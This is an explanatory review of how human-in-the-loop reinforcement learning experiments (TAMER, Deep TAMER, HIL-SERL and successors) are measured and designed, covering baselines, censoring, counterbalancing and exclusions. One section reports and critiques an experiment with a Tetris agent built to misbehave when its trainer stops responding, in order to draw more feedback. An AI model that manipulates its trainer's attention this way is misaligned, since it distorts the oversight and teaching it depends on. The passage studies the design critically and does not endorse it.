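| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

At game 3, TAMER scores 13 times as high as the next best method, but the genetic algorithm's peak score is almost 9,000 times TAMER's. The methods with the highest peak scores learn nothing at first because they update only after a policy has played many games, up to 500 in one case.

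Only the TAMER row comes from Knox and Stone's own experiment. The other rows come from papers with different set-ups, and two of their entries for game 3 make TAMER look better by comparison than it should. Policy iteration began with hand-coded weights that already cleared about 30 lines per game, so its "about 0" can only mean it had not yet learned anything. The designers of the relational method also tried a version that cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but rejected it because it had lost what it learned by the fifth game and eventually played worse than a random policy.

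Such losses were common among earlier agents that also fit a function to predict future reward. Knox and Stone found that every one they could check from published data fell to less than half of its peak performance. They report that TAMER clearly does not unlearn, but this claim rests on additional training by one of the researchers. Their nine trainers provide little evidence for it. Most had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent play any better, so most policies were no longer changing.

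Peak performance also tends to overstate how good the best policy is, because it is the highest of ten noisy averages, and the overstatement grows with the number of measurements. In game 9, for example, one agent cleared 809 lines, which alone added 90 lines to that game's average, although hardly any policy had changed. *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes an improved TAMER agent whose final performance was "anecdotally five to ten times as high". That would be roughly 330 to 660 lines, still far below the genetic algorithm.

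Knox and Stone ran both sides of the Mountain Car comparison themselves. The baseline was Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns from task reward. Its settings include the step size of its updates and how often it explores at random, and the settings that bring quick early gains may not produce the best policy later. Knox and Stone therefore tuned two versions, Sarsa-3 for the highest cumulative reward after three episodes and Sarsa-20 for the highest after twenty.

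On average, the TAMER agents trained by nineteen people outperformed Sarsa-3 throughout the twenty episodes. They outperformed Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes and performed about equally well after that. TAMER's cumulative reward stayed above that of both for the whole run, but its lead over Sarsa-20 came from those first five episodes. Without the episode-by-episode curve, a reader might have mistaken that lead for evidence of a better final policy. If Knox and Stone had compared TAMER only with Sarsa-3, it would have looked better at every point.

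The result also varied with the trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers beat both versions of Sarsa, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone chose both groups by their agents' scores, so luck probably accounts for some of the gap between them.

### TAMER+RL: a fast start and a good finish

If agents learn quickly from people but reach better policies in the long run with task reward, they could use both. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, used reward models from two finished TAMER sessions to guide a Sarsa(λ) agent in Mountain Car. They called this approach TAMER+RL and tested eight ways of combining the reward models with Sarsa(λ). They judged each combination separately on final performance (the mean over the last 100 of 500 episodes) and on cumulative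 reward over all 500. To succeed on either measure, a combination had to beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and an agent that only followed the reward model.

The most effective method, which they later named action biasing, affects only the choice of action. The agent takes

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + \beta\,\hat H(s,a)\,\big]$$

where *Q* is Sarsa's own estimate of the return, $\hat H$ is the reward model, and the weight β shrinks by 2% after every episode. After 100 episodes, β is down to 13% of its initial value, and after 400 it is down to 0.03%. The last 100 episodes therefore measure what Sarsa has learned, with practically no help from the trainer's model. A related method, control sharing, lets the reward model choose the action outright with a probability that shrinks at the same rate.

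One of the two reward models came from a trainer near the middle of the nineteen, and the other from the best. With the typical model, several combinations succeeded on both measures. With the best model, the same combinations still finished with better policies than the reward model alone, but only action biasing and control sharing also earned more cumulative reward. Presumably, a very good trainer's agent starts so well that a learner that still has to explore struggles to match its cumulative reward within 500 episodes.

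To check whether Sarsa would reach the same level with more time, Knox and Stone ran it alone for 1,000 episodes, ten times with each of two sets of initial *Q* values. In the last 100 episodes it needed about 103 steps per episode with high initial values and 99 with low ones. Almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 episodes with low initial values were still ahead. Knox and Stone concluded that the combinations reached levels of performance that Sarsa could not reach in twice the training time "(and possibly ever)". "Possibly ever" goes beyond the evidence, because they had tuned Sarsa for cumulative reward over 500 episodes, not for its final policy after 1,000. The difference matters because the high initial values, which gave better results over 500 episodes, gave worse ones at the end of 1,000.

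Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, turned the standard into four explicit criteria. A method had to beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and the reward model alone, on both cumulative reward and performance at the end of the run. They repeated the test in Mountain Car and added cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing met all four criteria on both tasks. Adding the predicted human reward to the task reward, the most obvious way to combine them, made no significant difference to Sarsa in cart pole. They also plotted results over a range of β, whereas in 2010 they had reported only results for each method's best β, which a user could not know before running the experiment.

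The 2010 design did not count the episodes in which a person trained the agent before the run began, so the combined agent started with an advantage from training that the results left out. In 2012, Knox and Stone also tested a version in which the trainer could step in while the agent was learning from task reward, and in that version they counted every episode.

This version let Knox and Stone test whether an agent benefits from learning alone before a trainer joins. The mean over the whole run was unsuitable for this test because agents trained late perform poorly in all the episodes before training. They therefore dropped the first *n* episodes for agents that a trainer joined after *n* episodes, and the last *n* for agents that had a trainer from the start. Both windows then had the same length and began with the first episode of human training. The agents that had first learned alone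 did better in three cases out of four and about equally well in the other. Knox and Stone write that the results "conclusively" show the benefit, but each condition had only three runs, and one of the two researchers was the trainer in all of them.

### Episodes, steps, minutes and presses

All these curves have episodes on the horizontal axis, but the amount of experience in an episode varies. On a Tetris board ten cells wide, clearing a line takes two and a half four-cell pieces. A game of 66 lines therefore lasts about 165 pieces, while one of 586,103 lines lasts almost 1.5 million. In Mountain Car, a worse agent gets more experience per episode because it takes longer to reach the top. The cumulative reward there is minus the number of steps taken, so it measures both how well the agent did and how much experience it used.

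*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used wall-clock time instead. It replaced TAMER's weighted sum of features with a neural network so that the agent could learn the Atari game Bowling from screen images. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's by 15 minutes. Double DQN and A3C, two leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and neither did the original TAMER with five trainers.

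The comparison between Deep TAMER and the two autonomous algorithms changes when other axes are used. The number of steps below is based on Deep TAMER's speed of about 20 steps per second.

| Horizontal axis | Deep TAMER | Double DQN and A3C, full training |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the game | about 18,000 | 50 to 100 million |
| Trainer's minutes | 15, or 25 with practice | 0 |
| Presses of feedback | about 1,000 | 0 |

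Autonomous algorithms take thousands of times as many steps as Deep TAMER, but they require no human time or button presses. The choice of measure hardly mattered in Bowling, because several algorithms of that period scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270 even after days of training. On a task that an autonomous agent can learn, the better method would depend on whether a quarter of an hour of someone's attention is worth more than a few days of computing.

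The result also depends on when timing starts. Before the recorded 15 minutes, each trainer had played two games and practised training for ten minutes. Warnell and colleagues had also pretrained the image-processing part of the network on screens from random play, while Double DQN and A3C had to learn to interpret the screen within the 15 minutes. A stricter comparison would have given them the same pretrained network or added the pretraining time to Deep TAMER's total.

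The 7-minute figure also depends on how well the trainers played, because it is a time to threshold and the threshold was their average over two games each. Worse players would have set a lower threshold and made the algorithm look faster. After the full 15 minutes, six of the nine trainers had an agent that played better than they did.

An axis that counts presses would also favour Deep TAMER over the original TAMER because Deep TAMER stores each press and learns from it repeatedly. In 100 steps, it typically makes about four updates from new feedback and another ten from stored feedback. This is a real advantage because it saves the trainer effort, but it would not show on an axis that counted updates.

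Training times for physical robots need to specify whether they cover the whole session or only the active training. One of the Nexi sessions described earlier lasted more than twice as long as the active training within it. Session length is the better measure of the demand on the trainer, who has to sit through all of it, while active training time is more informative about the algorithm.

### When a person helps the agent to succeed

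A curve recorded during training reflects more than the quality of the current policy. The agent may still be exploring at random, its policy keeps changing, and a running average over the last 20 episodes lags the current policy by about ten episodes. To avoid these problems, researchers can use a frozen-policy test, in which they pause the agent's learning, run the policy alone on fresh episodes and then resume training. Tetris experiments published in 2012 used this test every 80 steps. Online performance is still the right measure when mistakes during training cause harm, as when a car learns on a real road.

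The difference becomes much larger when the trainer can take control. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL. A robot arm starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, then practises while a person watches and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse. The robot learns from these corrections and from a reward based on an image classifier that detects whether the task is complete.

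Suppose the policy alone would succeed in a fraction *p* of episodes, and the person rescues a fraction *q* of the episodes that would otherwise have failed. The success rate during training is then

$$p + (1-p)\,q$$

If the policy succeeds on its own in 40% of attempts (*p* = 0.4) and the person rescues 90% of its failures (*q* = 0.9), the measured success rate is 94%, even though the policy usually fails without help. If the policy later improves to *p* = 0.8 but the person relaxes and rescues only half of the failures, the measured success rate falls to 90%, although the policy now succeeds twice as often on its own.

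Luo, Xu and colleagues write that the true success rate of their main baseline, HG-DAgger, was probably lower than the rate shown in its training curve, because interventions often led to success. HG-DAgger imitates the person's corrections instead of learning from reward. The same problem affects the early part of HIL-SERL's curve. They therefore also evaluated the policies after training, usually in 100 trials per task. The table gives results for five of their tasks, with cycle time, the time a robot needs to complete the task once, as a second measure of quality.

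| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success: HG-DAgger | Success: HIL-SERL | Cycle time: HG-DAgger (s) | Cycle time: HIL-SERL (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand over an object | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

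HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial on every task, so success rate alone could not have shown whether further training was still improving its policies, but cycle time could. A policy that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 trials in a row, so even a perfect score leaves some doubt about reliability. The paper's headline range of 1 to 2.5 hours of training leaves out the timing belt task, which took six hours.

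They also tracked the intervention rate, the share of time steps in an episode during which the person was in control. It fell to zero for HIL-SERL, which supports the claim that the robot had learned to work alone. The rate alone would be weak evidence, because it also falls when the person gets tired or more tolerant of mistakes.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University separated the two kinds of measurement more strictly in *ReF-HIL*. They counted a training episode as a success only if the robot completed it without any intervention. This prevents human help from inflating the success rate, but it can understate the robot's ability, since the person may step in when the robot would have recovered by itself. After training, they tested each final policy without human help in three batches of 20 episodes. Their method reached 90% success on five tasks after 18 to 63 minutes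 of active training, and its final policies scored between 91.7% and 100%.

The times may be somewhat too short if they come from the 20-episode running average used for the learning curves, as seems likely. A policy with a true success rate of 80% succeeds in at least 18 of 20 episodes about one time in five, and a running average gives it another chance to do so after every episode. Requiring the agent to stay above the threshold for a while would prevent such lucky crossings. The final tests suggest that the policies did reach 90%, though perhaps a little later than reported.

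Luo, Wang and colleagues also ran HIL-SERL on their five tasks, and its final policies succeeded in 0% to 16.7% of episodes, which is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores of 2024. The tasks and the robot were different, and the team had to adapt the public code to its own equipment, but the amount of training may also matter. HIL-SERL's original results took between one and six hours of training, so a comparison that ends soon after a faster method has succeeded would test HIL-SERL early in its learning, as a test at 15 minutes would with agent B in the worked example. *Res-HIL* (2026), which tests another successor to HIL-SERL, reports that HIL-SERL trailed within the same training budget and later reached comparable performance on two insertion tasks, though it never solved either of the two cable tasks.

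The plus-or-minus figures in the ReF-HIL results describe the variation between batches of test episodes, as Luo, Wang and colleagues state. They do not measure how much the result would change if someone trained the robot again.

### Agents that never reach the threshold

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares HIL-SERL with PACT and lists "run time" as one of its measures. On the hardest of five tasks, an assembly job, PACT reached 62.5% success in a run of 122.1 minutes, while HIL-SERL reached only 10% in 142.6 minutes. Because the success rates differ so much, the run times alone don't show how much faster PACT learned. If the threshold is 60% success, the time HIL-SERL would have needed is unknown, because it was still far below that level when its run ended.

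Statisticians call such an observation censored. The correct record for agent *i* consists of two values, the time at which observation ended and whether the agent had reached the threshold:

$$y_i = \min(T_i, C_i), \qquad \delta_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } T_i \le C_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $T_i$ is the time to threshold and $C_i$ is the time at which training stopped.

Suppose six agents each have their own trainer. Four reach the threshold after 8, 12, 15 and 20 minutes. The fifth is still below it when its trainer leaves after 10 minutes, and the sixth is still below it when the experiment ends at 30. Averaging only the four successes gives 13.75 minutes but leaves out the other two agents. Including their stopping times gives 15.8 minutes but counts the trainer who left after 10 minutes as one of the fastest.

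The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which is standard in medical trials, uses each agent for as long as it was under observation. It estimates the share of agents that have not yet reached the threshold by time *t* as

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ agents reach the threshold at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ were still in training and below it just before. In the example, all six agents are under observation at 8 minutes, but only four remain at 12, because one has succeeded and one trainer has left. By 20 minutes the estimate is

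$$\frac56 \times \frac34 \times \frac23 \times \frac12 \approx 0.21$$

so about 79% of agents would have reached the threshold by then. The median time is 15 minutes, the first point at which the estimate falls below one half. The sixth agent does not affect the median, however long it might have needed.

The method assumes that trainers who leave early have agents with the same prospects as those who stay. This is doubtful with human trainers. The Tetris trainers stopped because they thought their agents could not get any better, and departures for that reason bias the estimate. An experimenter can avoid the assumption by keeping everyone for a fixed period and reporting the share of agents that succeed within it, as Knox and Stone did in their grid world. Some agents, like agent A with a threshold of 80%, would never reach the threshold however long training lasted. If a group includes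 such agents, its mean time to threshold is infinite, but the median and the share that succeed still make sense.

The same problem arises when researchers measure how quickly a trained robot completes its task within a single episode. *Res-HIL* reports cycle times only for successful episodes. HIL-SERL was the fastest method on the three insertion tasks, at 2.04 to 2.65 seconds, but has no times for the cable tasks because it never completed them. Averaging each method's times over the tasks it solved would favor methods that failed the slow ones. *Res-HIL* avoids this by limiting its overall comparison to methods that have a time for all five tasks.

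Luo, Wang and colleagues instead count a failed episode as if it had lasted until the step limit. This keeps failures in the average but makes the result depend on the limit. In one task, the robot has at most 150 steps to push a T-shaped block into position. Their method succeeded every time and averaged 69.3 steps, while HG-DAgger succeeded in 86.7% of episodes and averaged 66.6, so HG-DAgger looks slightly quicker. Failures contribute 20 steps to its average (13.3% of 150), so its successful episodes averaged about 54 steps. With a limit of 200 steps and the same failures, its overall average would have been 73.3, making it look slower than their method.

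## How is a training session turned into a controlled experiment?

If agents trained with one algorithm outscore agents trained with another, the cause may be the algorithm, or its trainers may have had more skill, more practice or a better reason to try hard. Researchers design their experiments to rule out as many of these differences between trainers as they can.

### One method per trainer, or all of them

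In a between-subject design, each trainer uses one method. In a within-subject design, as *StudyAlign* (2025) describes it, every participant goes through the same conditions and researchers counterbalance the order, so some people begin with one condition and some with another. To see what each design protects against, think of a score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{trainer's skill} + \text{method} + \text{position} + \text{noise}$$

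If different people use each method, a few skilled trainers in one group can make a poor method look good. Researchers can avoid this by having each person use both methods and subtracting one of that person's scores from the other, which cancels out skill. The effect of using a method first or second also cancels out if equal numbers of people take each order.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used a counterbalanced within-subject design. Ten reinforcement learning practitioners taught a simulated hopping robot, once by comparing clips in pairs and once by comparing groups of clips. The person who trained the best agent overall, using the group interface, also trained the second-best of the ten pairwise agents. In a between-subject study with five people per interface, this person would have made whichever interface they used look better.

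Counterbalancing needs equal numbers of trainers in each order, and tossing a coin for each trainer does not guarantee this. Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011), in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, had 16 computer science students teach agents both by feedback and by demonstration. In Cart Pole, a simulated coin toss put feedback first for 14 of the 16. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven in about one in 240 studies of this size. If the two methods were equally good and going second added 10 points, demonstration would get the bonus from 14 people and feedback from two, making demonstration look 7.5 points better on average. Assigning exactly half the trainers to each order would have prevented this.

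Assigning equal numbers of trainers to each order doesn't solve the problem if experience with one method helps the other more than the reverse. In the same study, feedback gained more from going second than demonstration did, and the two methods performed almost equally when each went second (though only two people used feedback second in Cart Pole). An average over both orders would describe neither newcomers nor experienced trainers. *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (2025) describes how to detect such carry-over by randomising the order and analysing each order separately. If researchers find it, they can still compare everyone's first session, but they lose half the data and no longer have the same trainers in both groups.

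The order of the examples can matter as well. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants judged a text classifier's outputs over several rounds and wrongly came to believe that it was getting more accurate. This happened even in the group that gave no feedback. Without that group, the researchers might have attributed the belief to giving feedback. Everyone had seen the outputs in the same order, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a counterbalanced order to test whether the order was responsible.

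### Practice and instructions

Trainers do practice runs so that the experiment doesn't measure how quickly they learn the controls. Before training an agent in Mountain Car, Knox and Stone's trainers drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. A trainer who has never seen a good run might be satisfied with any run that reaches the top.

A fixed amount of practice still leaves some people better prepared than others, so *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) set a standard to reach before teaching. In the study, 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a car in a racing game through imitation learning, in which an agent copies a person's demonstrations instead of learning from approval. Each person first had to drive three good laps in a row or make 20 attempts, which took about four minutes on average.

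Preparation can also change which method performs better. Knox, Taylor and Stone compared their 2011 Mountain Car results with results from 2009, when the trainers had prepared more and had heard the high scores announced. The agents trained by feedback in 2009 performed much better during teaching than those in 2011, and nearly as well as the people who gave demonstrations in 2011. The two studies differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

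Scripts keep the experimenter from coaching one group more than another. In 2009, Knox and Stone read instructions for training a Tetris agent aloud to people from outside computer science and emailed a different version to AI students and postdocs. Both versions included the same advice on strategy, such as punishing more and rewarding less until the agent does what the trainer wants, then rewarding it heavily. Any difference between experts and laypeople could partly reflect how they received their instructions. Trainers might also have given different feedback, and got different results, without the advice.

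Changing a script halfway through a study makes it hard to tell whether the new script caused any later improvement. After 11 students had finished, Knox, Taylor and Stone began telling people to give feedback frequently. Agents trained by feedback then did better, but so did agents trained by demonstration, even though the new advice was not about demonstrations. The later students may have been better teachers, or the improvement may have been chance. The researchers could have separated these possibilities by assigning the old and new instructions at random.

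### Does it matter whether people know they are teaching?

Trainers may also behave differently depending on what they believe about the agent. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested this with undergraduates and a TAMER agent that played Tetris. They told 27 people that the agent was learning from their feedback, and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of a learning agent. In fact, the agent was learning from both groups.

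The researchers thought people who knew they were teaching might stop giving feedback once the agent seemed good enough, in which case deceiving trainers would produce better agents. But they also thought these people might pay more attention and teach better. They tested each agent's frozen policy over 20 games after every 80 pieces, up to 720. They found no significant difference between the groups in how often trainers gave feedback or how many lines the agents cleared.

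A non-significant result can come from a true lack of difference or from too little data. To tell these apart, Knox and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

$$B_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no difference})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{some difference})}$$

The second hypothesis has to specify which differences are plausible. The analysis used a standard choice that puts half of the probability on differences larger than one standard deviation. The Bayes factor was 4.28 for final performance and 4.67 for feedback frequency, so the data were more than four times more probable if the belief made no difference than under the second hypothesis. Someone who began with even odds would then give "no difference" a probability of 81% for performance (4.28/5.28) and 82% for frequency.

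Knox and colleagues follow a convention that treats any value above 3 as substantial evidence. But with groups of 27 and 30, this calculation cannot give more than about 5, even if the two averages are identical. The results therefore gave close to the strongest support for "no difference" that the experiment could have produced, but that support is modest. A 95% confidence interval for groups of this size extends about half a standard deviation on either side of the observed difference. The experiment is evidence against a large effect of believing that one is teaching, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

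The agent in that experiment was learning, so what each person saw depended partly on their own earlier feedback. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, removed this dependence with the opposite deception. They told 60 people that a robot arm was learning from their corrections in real time, but it was following a script. The robot was set to succeed in 25% of its 64 trials in the low-competence conditions and 75% in the high-competence conditions.

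People withheld necessary corrections more often from the incompetent robot and gave more unnecessary ones to the competent robot. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its errors. Because the robots were scripted, corrections could not change their competence. With a real learner, they would have, and it would have been hard to tell whether the robot's competence affected the corrections or the corrections affected its competence. However, an experiment with scripted robots cannot test whether the corrections would have taught them anything.

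### When to stop, and what to pay

If trainers can stop whenever they like, the final score depends on their standards and patience as well as on the method. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison* avoided this by giving everyone seven three-minute rounds of feedback with each interface. But a fixed session cannot show whether ordinary users would stop too early. To study that, Zhu and colleagues let people stop whenever they were satisfied, once they had tested their agent at least four times.

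Half of the participants in the InterPReT study could only give demonstrations. The other half used InterPReT, which also accepts written instructions and uses a language model to turn them into the policy's structure. Both groups' agents drove at similar speeds on the training track, averaging 51.5 with InterPReT and 49.6 with demonstrations alone. The InterPReT group used 44% less demonstration data but took about 36 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the other group. The difference in time was not significant, but it shows why a study that lets participants decide when to stop should report training time as well as the amount of data.

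Zhu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin the researchers choose. With a margin of 9 points of speed, the result was just significant (p = 0.044). In later tests, InterPReT's advantage was 8.1 points on unfamiliar tracks, 8.5 from awkward starting positions and 11.0 with random errors added to the controls. The researchers count all three as improvements, although the first two are smaller than the margin they used to call the groups equivalent.

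Payment can motivate trainers to keep trying and to care about the score the experimenter will use. In 2009, Knox and Stone offered a choice of Russian vodka or a meal to whoever trained the best Tetris agent. People could practise as much as they liked, but only their first declared attempt counted, so nobody could submit the best of several. Zhu and colleagues paid trainers $15 plus up to $5, depending on how fast the agent drove from an unknown position on the training track. Hiding the position discouraged people from preparing the agent for one start. The bonus gave them no reason to prepare it for the other tracks on which the researchers later tested it.

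Paying participants by results can also exaggerate a difference between methods, because people with the worse method earn less and may put in less effort if they notice. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), a study of people who learn from other people's solutions, avoided unequal pay by ranking each participant's score, which depended partly on how well their learners did, only against others in the same condition and generation. The bonus was the percentile rank times £1.40, so it averaged about £0.70 in every condition. Wang and colleagues told participants that their pay depended on the robot's success, but then gave everyone the maximum because the script had made success less likely for some of them.

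### Whom to leave out

Some participants walk away from the keyboard or misunderstand the task, and researchers have good reason to exclude them. Choosing the exclusion rule after seeing the results is risky, because several reasonable rules usually exist and one of them may produce a significant difference.

Preregistration, which means recording the plan before collecting data, guards against this. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* reports two preregistered rules, which excluded anyone who took more than 25 minutes and anyone who left moves out of a demonstration, since the next participants couldn't copy an incomplete solution. Neither rule depends on how good the solution was. A time limit can still introduce bias if one condition takes longer than another, so readers need to know how many participants each condition lost.

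Zhu and colleagues recruited 39 people. Four did not finish, and the researchers excluded one more because their agent's speed was over three standard deviations from the average. This agent averaged 7.3, slightly worse than a car that always steers left, so the exclusion is understandable. But including its score would have lowered its group's average by about 2.4 points, more than the 1.9 points that separated the groups on the training track. If the person was in the group without instructions, including them would have made the equivalence test non-significant. When an exclusion depends on the outcome, it is best to report the analysis both with and without the excluded person.

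### An agent that misbehaves when its trainer stops responding

The second experiment by Knox and colleagues shows how much can depend on controls and exclusions. It tested whether an agent could get more feedback by playing badly whenever its trainer became less responsive. The researchers expected the extra feedback to improve the agent's learning by giving it more examples.

They also changed the instructions. In the first experiment, they had asked people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. This time they asked people to press it if they felt it was "necessary", hoping to lower the usual rate of feedback and leave more room for it to rise.

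The agent tracked how often its trainer had responded recently. After each piece, with *x* = 1 if the trainer had given feedback and *x* = 0 otherwise, it calculated

$$a \leftarrow 0.2\,a + x, \qquad b \leftarrow 0.2\,b + 1, \qquad f = \frac{a}{b}$$

For someone who has responded to every piece for a while, *f* is 1. One missed piece lowers it to 0.2, and a second to 0.04. The agent then ranked the possible placements by predicted human reward and chose at random among the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst. The lower *f* was, the more likely the agent was to choose a bad placement.

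The experiment had three groups. Nineteen people trained a greedy agent, which always took the placement it predicted they would like most. Thirty trained the reactive agent described above. If the reactive group had given more feedback than the greedy group, people might have been responding to the agent playing worse when they stopped paying attention, or they might just give more feedback to any agent that makes more mistakes.

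The third group, of 30 people, was a yoked control designed to separate these explanations. Suppose Ann is in the reactive group and Ben is her match in the yoked group. While Ann trains her agent, the computer records *f* after every piece. Ben then trains a new agent, which learns only from his feedback and uses its own reward model to rank placements. But how badly it chooses to play on, say, the fiftieth piece depends on Ann's value of *f* at that piece. If Ann had stopped responding around then, both agents are likely to play badly, whatever feedback Ben gives.

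Ann's and Ben's agents therefore follow the same schedule of misbehaviour, but only Ann's responds to its trainer. Comparing the reactive and yoked groups would show the effect of that response, while comparing the yoked and greedy groups would show the effect of misbehaviour alone. The match is imperfect because the two agents have different reward models and draw their actions at random, so Ben does not see the same mistakes as Ann.

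The greedy agents learned significantly better than both the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the yoked ones (p = 0.024), while those two groups did not differ significantly. The researchers had turned off misbehaviour for the tests, so the low scores reflect what the agents had learned. Since the yoked agents also learned worse, misbehaviour seems to have harmed learning whether or not it responded to the trainer. Feedback frequency did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

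At the ninth test, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line per game, 47 cleared more than 100, and only two cleared between 5 and 20. Because the scores form two clusters, hardly any agents score near their group's average, which depends largely on how many of them learned to play at all. Reporting the proportion that succeeded, along with the typical score of those that did, would be more informative.

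Knox and colleagues then repeated the analysis with successful trainers only, because they argued that misbehaviour can be noticeable only if the agent would otherwise play well. They kept people whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines, a threshold in the gap between the two humps, and used data from the third test onward. When they removed someone from the reactive or yoked group, they also removed that person's match. This left 16 people in the greedy group and 10 in each of the others. The reactive group now gave more feedback than the greedy group, a marginally significant difference (p < 0.1).

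This evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that misbehaviour can increase feedback, or its stronger claim to establish the first causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention. Misbehaviour had affected which agents succeeded, so filtering by success undid the random assignment. The filter kept 84% of the greedy group but only a third of each of the others, partly because an unsuccessful trainer's match was removed too. Successful trainers also gave more feedback in every condition. A stricter selection of trainers could therefore have raised the reactive group's average even if misbehaviour had no effect on anyone's feedback.

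Knox and colleagues recognised this bias in the performance scores and based their conclusions about performance on the full sample. The same objection applies to feedback frequency, though they thought the filter was justified there. They also report no significant difference in feedback between the filtered reactive and yoked groups, the comparison that would show whether responding to the trainer matters. A new experiment could avoid the problem by first having everyone train a greedy agent to a set standard, then randomly assigning them to agents that do or don't misbehave.

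### Isolating what the person contributed

To measure how much of an agent's success came from its trainer, researchers need to change or remove the trainer's contribution while keeping the learner the same, because comparing two training methods does not show this.

The simplest comparison is with the same learner without feedback. A TAMER agent without feedback never updates its reward model, so its score shows what the initial settings and the features the programmer chose can achieve alone. In *InterPReT*, a language model supplied some knowledge of driving, which could have made the human instructions unnecessary. To test this, Zhu and colleagues reused the InterPReT group's demonstrations but had the language model design the policy without the group's instructions. These agents drove significantly worse in every condition tested. The comparison may favour InterPReT somewhat, because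 people had chosen their demonstrations while watching an agent that also followed their instructions.

An agent might also improve because feedback of any kind makes it try new actions. Giving it the same number of presses with random signs would test this. Replaying another trainer's presses at the same moments is a closer match to live training, because it also preserves the rhythm and the balance of approval and disapproval. If agents trained on the replay do as well as those with a live trainer, the content of the feedback contributed little. The yoked agents in the 2012 experiment still learned from their own trainers, so yoking did not test this.

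At the other end of the scale, researchers can replace the person with a hand-written reward that scores every action. For a TAMER agent, Knox and colleagues describe what such feedback would be: after each action, the task reward expected from then on if the agent played optimally. In Mountain Car, a program can estimate this. In Tetris, researchers would have to use a strong player's expected score instead. With *J* for the score in a frozen-policy test, the trainer's contribution can then be expressed as

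$$\frac{J_{\text{human}} - J_{\text{none}}}{J_{\text{dense}} - J_{\text{none}}}$$

If the agent clears 2 lines without feedback, 66 with a person's feedback and 130 with the hand-written reward, the person's feedback produced half the improvement that the hand-written reward did. This ratio can exceed one, because a simple reward model may be unable to represent the ideal feedback and may learn better from a person's cruder judgements.

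Researchers could also use a hand-written reward to find out why the misbehaving agents learned badly. Either these agents had seen less useful situations, or their frustrated trainers had given worse feedback. Knox and colleagues suggest taking the moves each agent had learned from and relabelling them all with one fixed reward function. If the greedy agents still performed better, the situations would be responsible, because all the agents would have feedback of the same quality.

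The person's contribution is harder to isolate when a program does part of the teaching. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, had 101 people take turns with a simulated co-teacher, whose lessons they could not see. In some conditions, the learner told the person something about what it already knew, either by summarising its current belief or by picking the statement that would best correct the person's outdated idea of what it knew. The corrective statements led to the best final result. But when Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the progress made in the participants' own rounds, corrective statements did better than no statements and no better than summaries. The final result alone would have made their effect on human teaching look larger.

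Finally, researchers can ask whether the trainer's time would have been better spent on something else, such as demonstrations. Knox, Taylor and Stone compared feedback with demonstration, using the same type of learner for both, one that bases its predictions on the most similar past examples. After every teaching episode, they tested the frozen policy on 1,000 new episodes. Demonstration did better in both Cart Pole and Mountain Car, but they treated this as a pilot result and ran no significance tests.

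Feedback and demonstration were given the same number of episodes, but not the same amount of human time. Good episodes are short in Mountain Car and long in Cart Pole. People performed better when demonstrating than the agents did under feedback, so demonstration took fewer steps per episode in Mountain Car and more in Cart Pole. Equal episodes therefore gave feedback more teaching time in Mountain Car and demonstration more in Cart Pole.

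Scores recorded during teaching were not enough to compare learning from demonstration with learning from feedback, because the person controls the agent during a demonstration, as in the robot takeovers described earlier. In Mountain Car, policies learned from demonstration consistently performed worse than the demonstrations, while policies learned from feedback performed about as well as they had during teaching.

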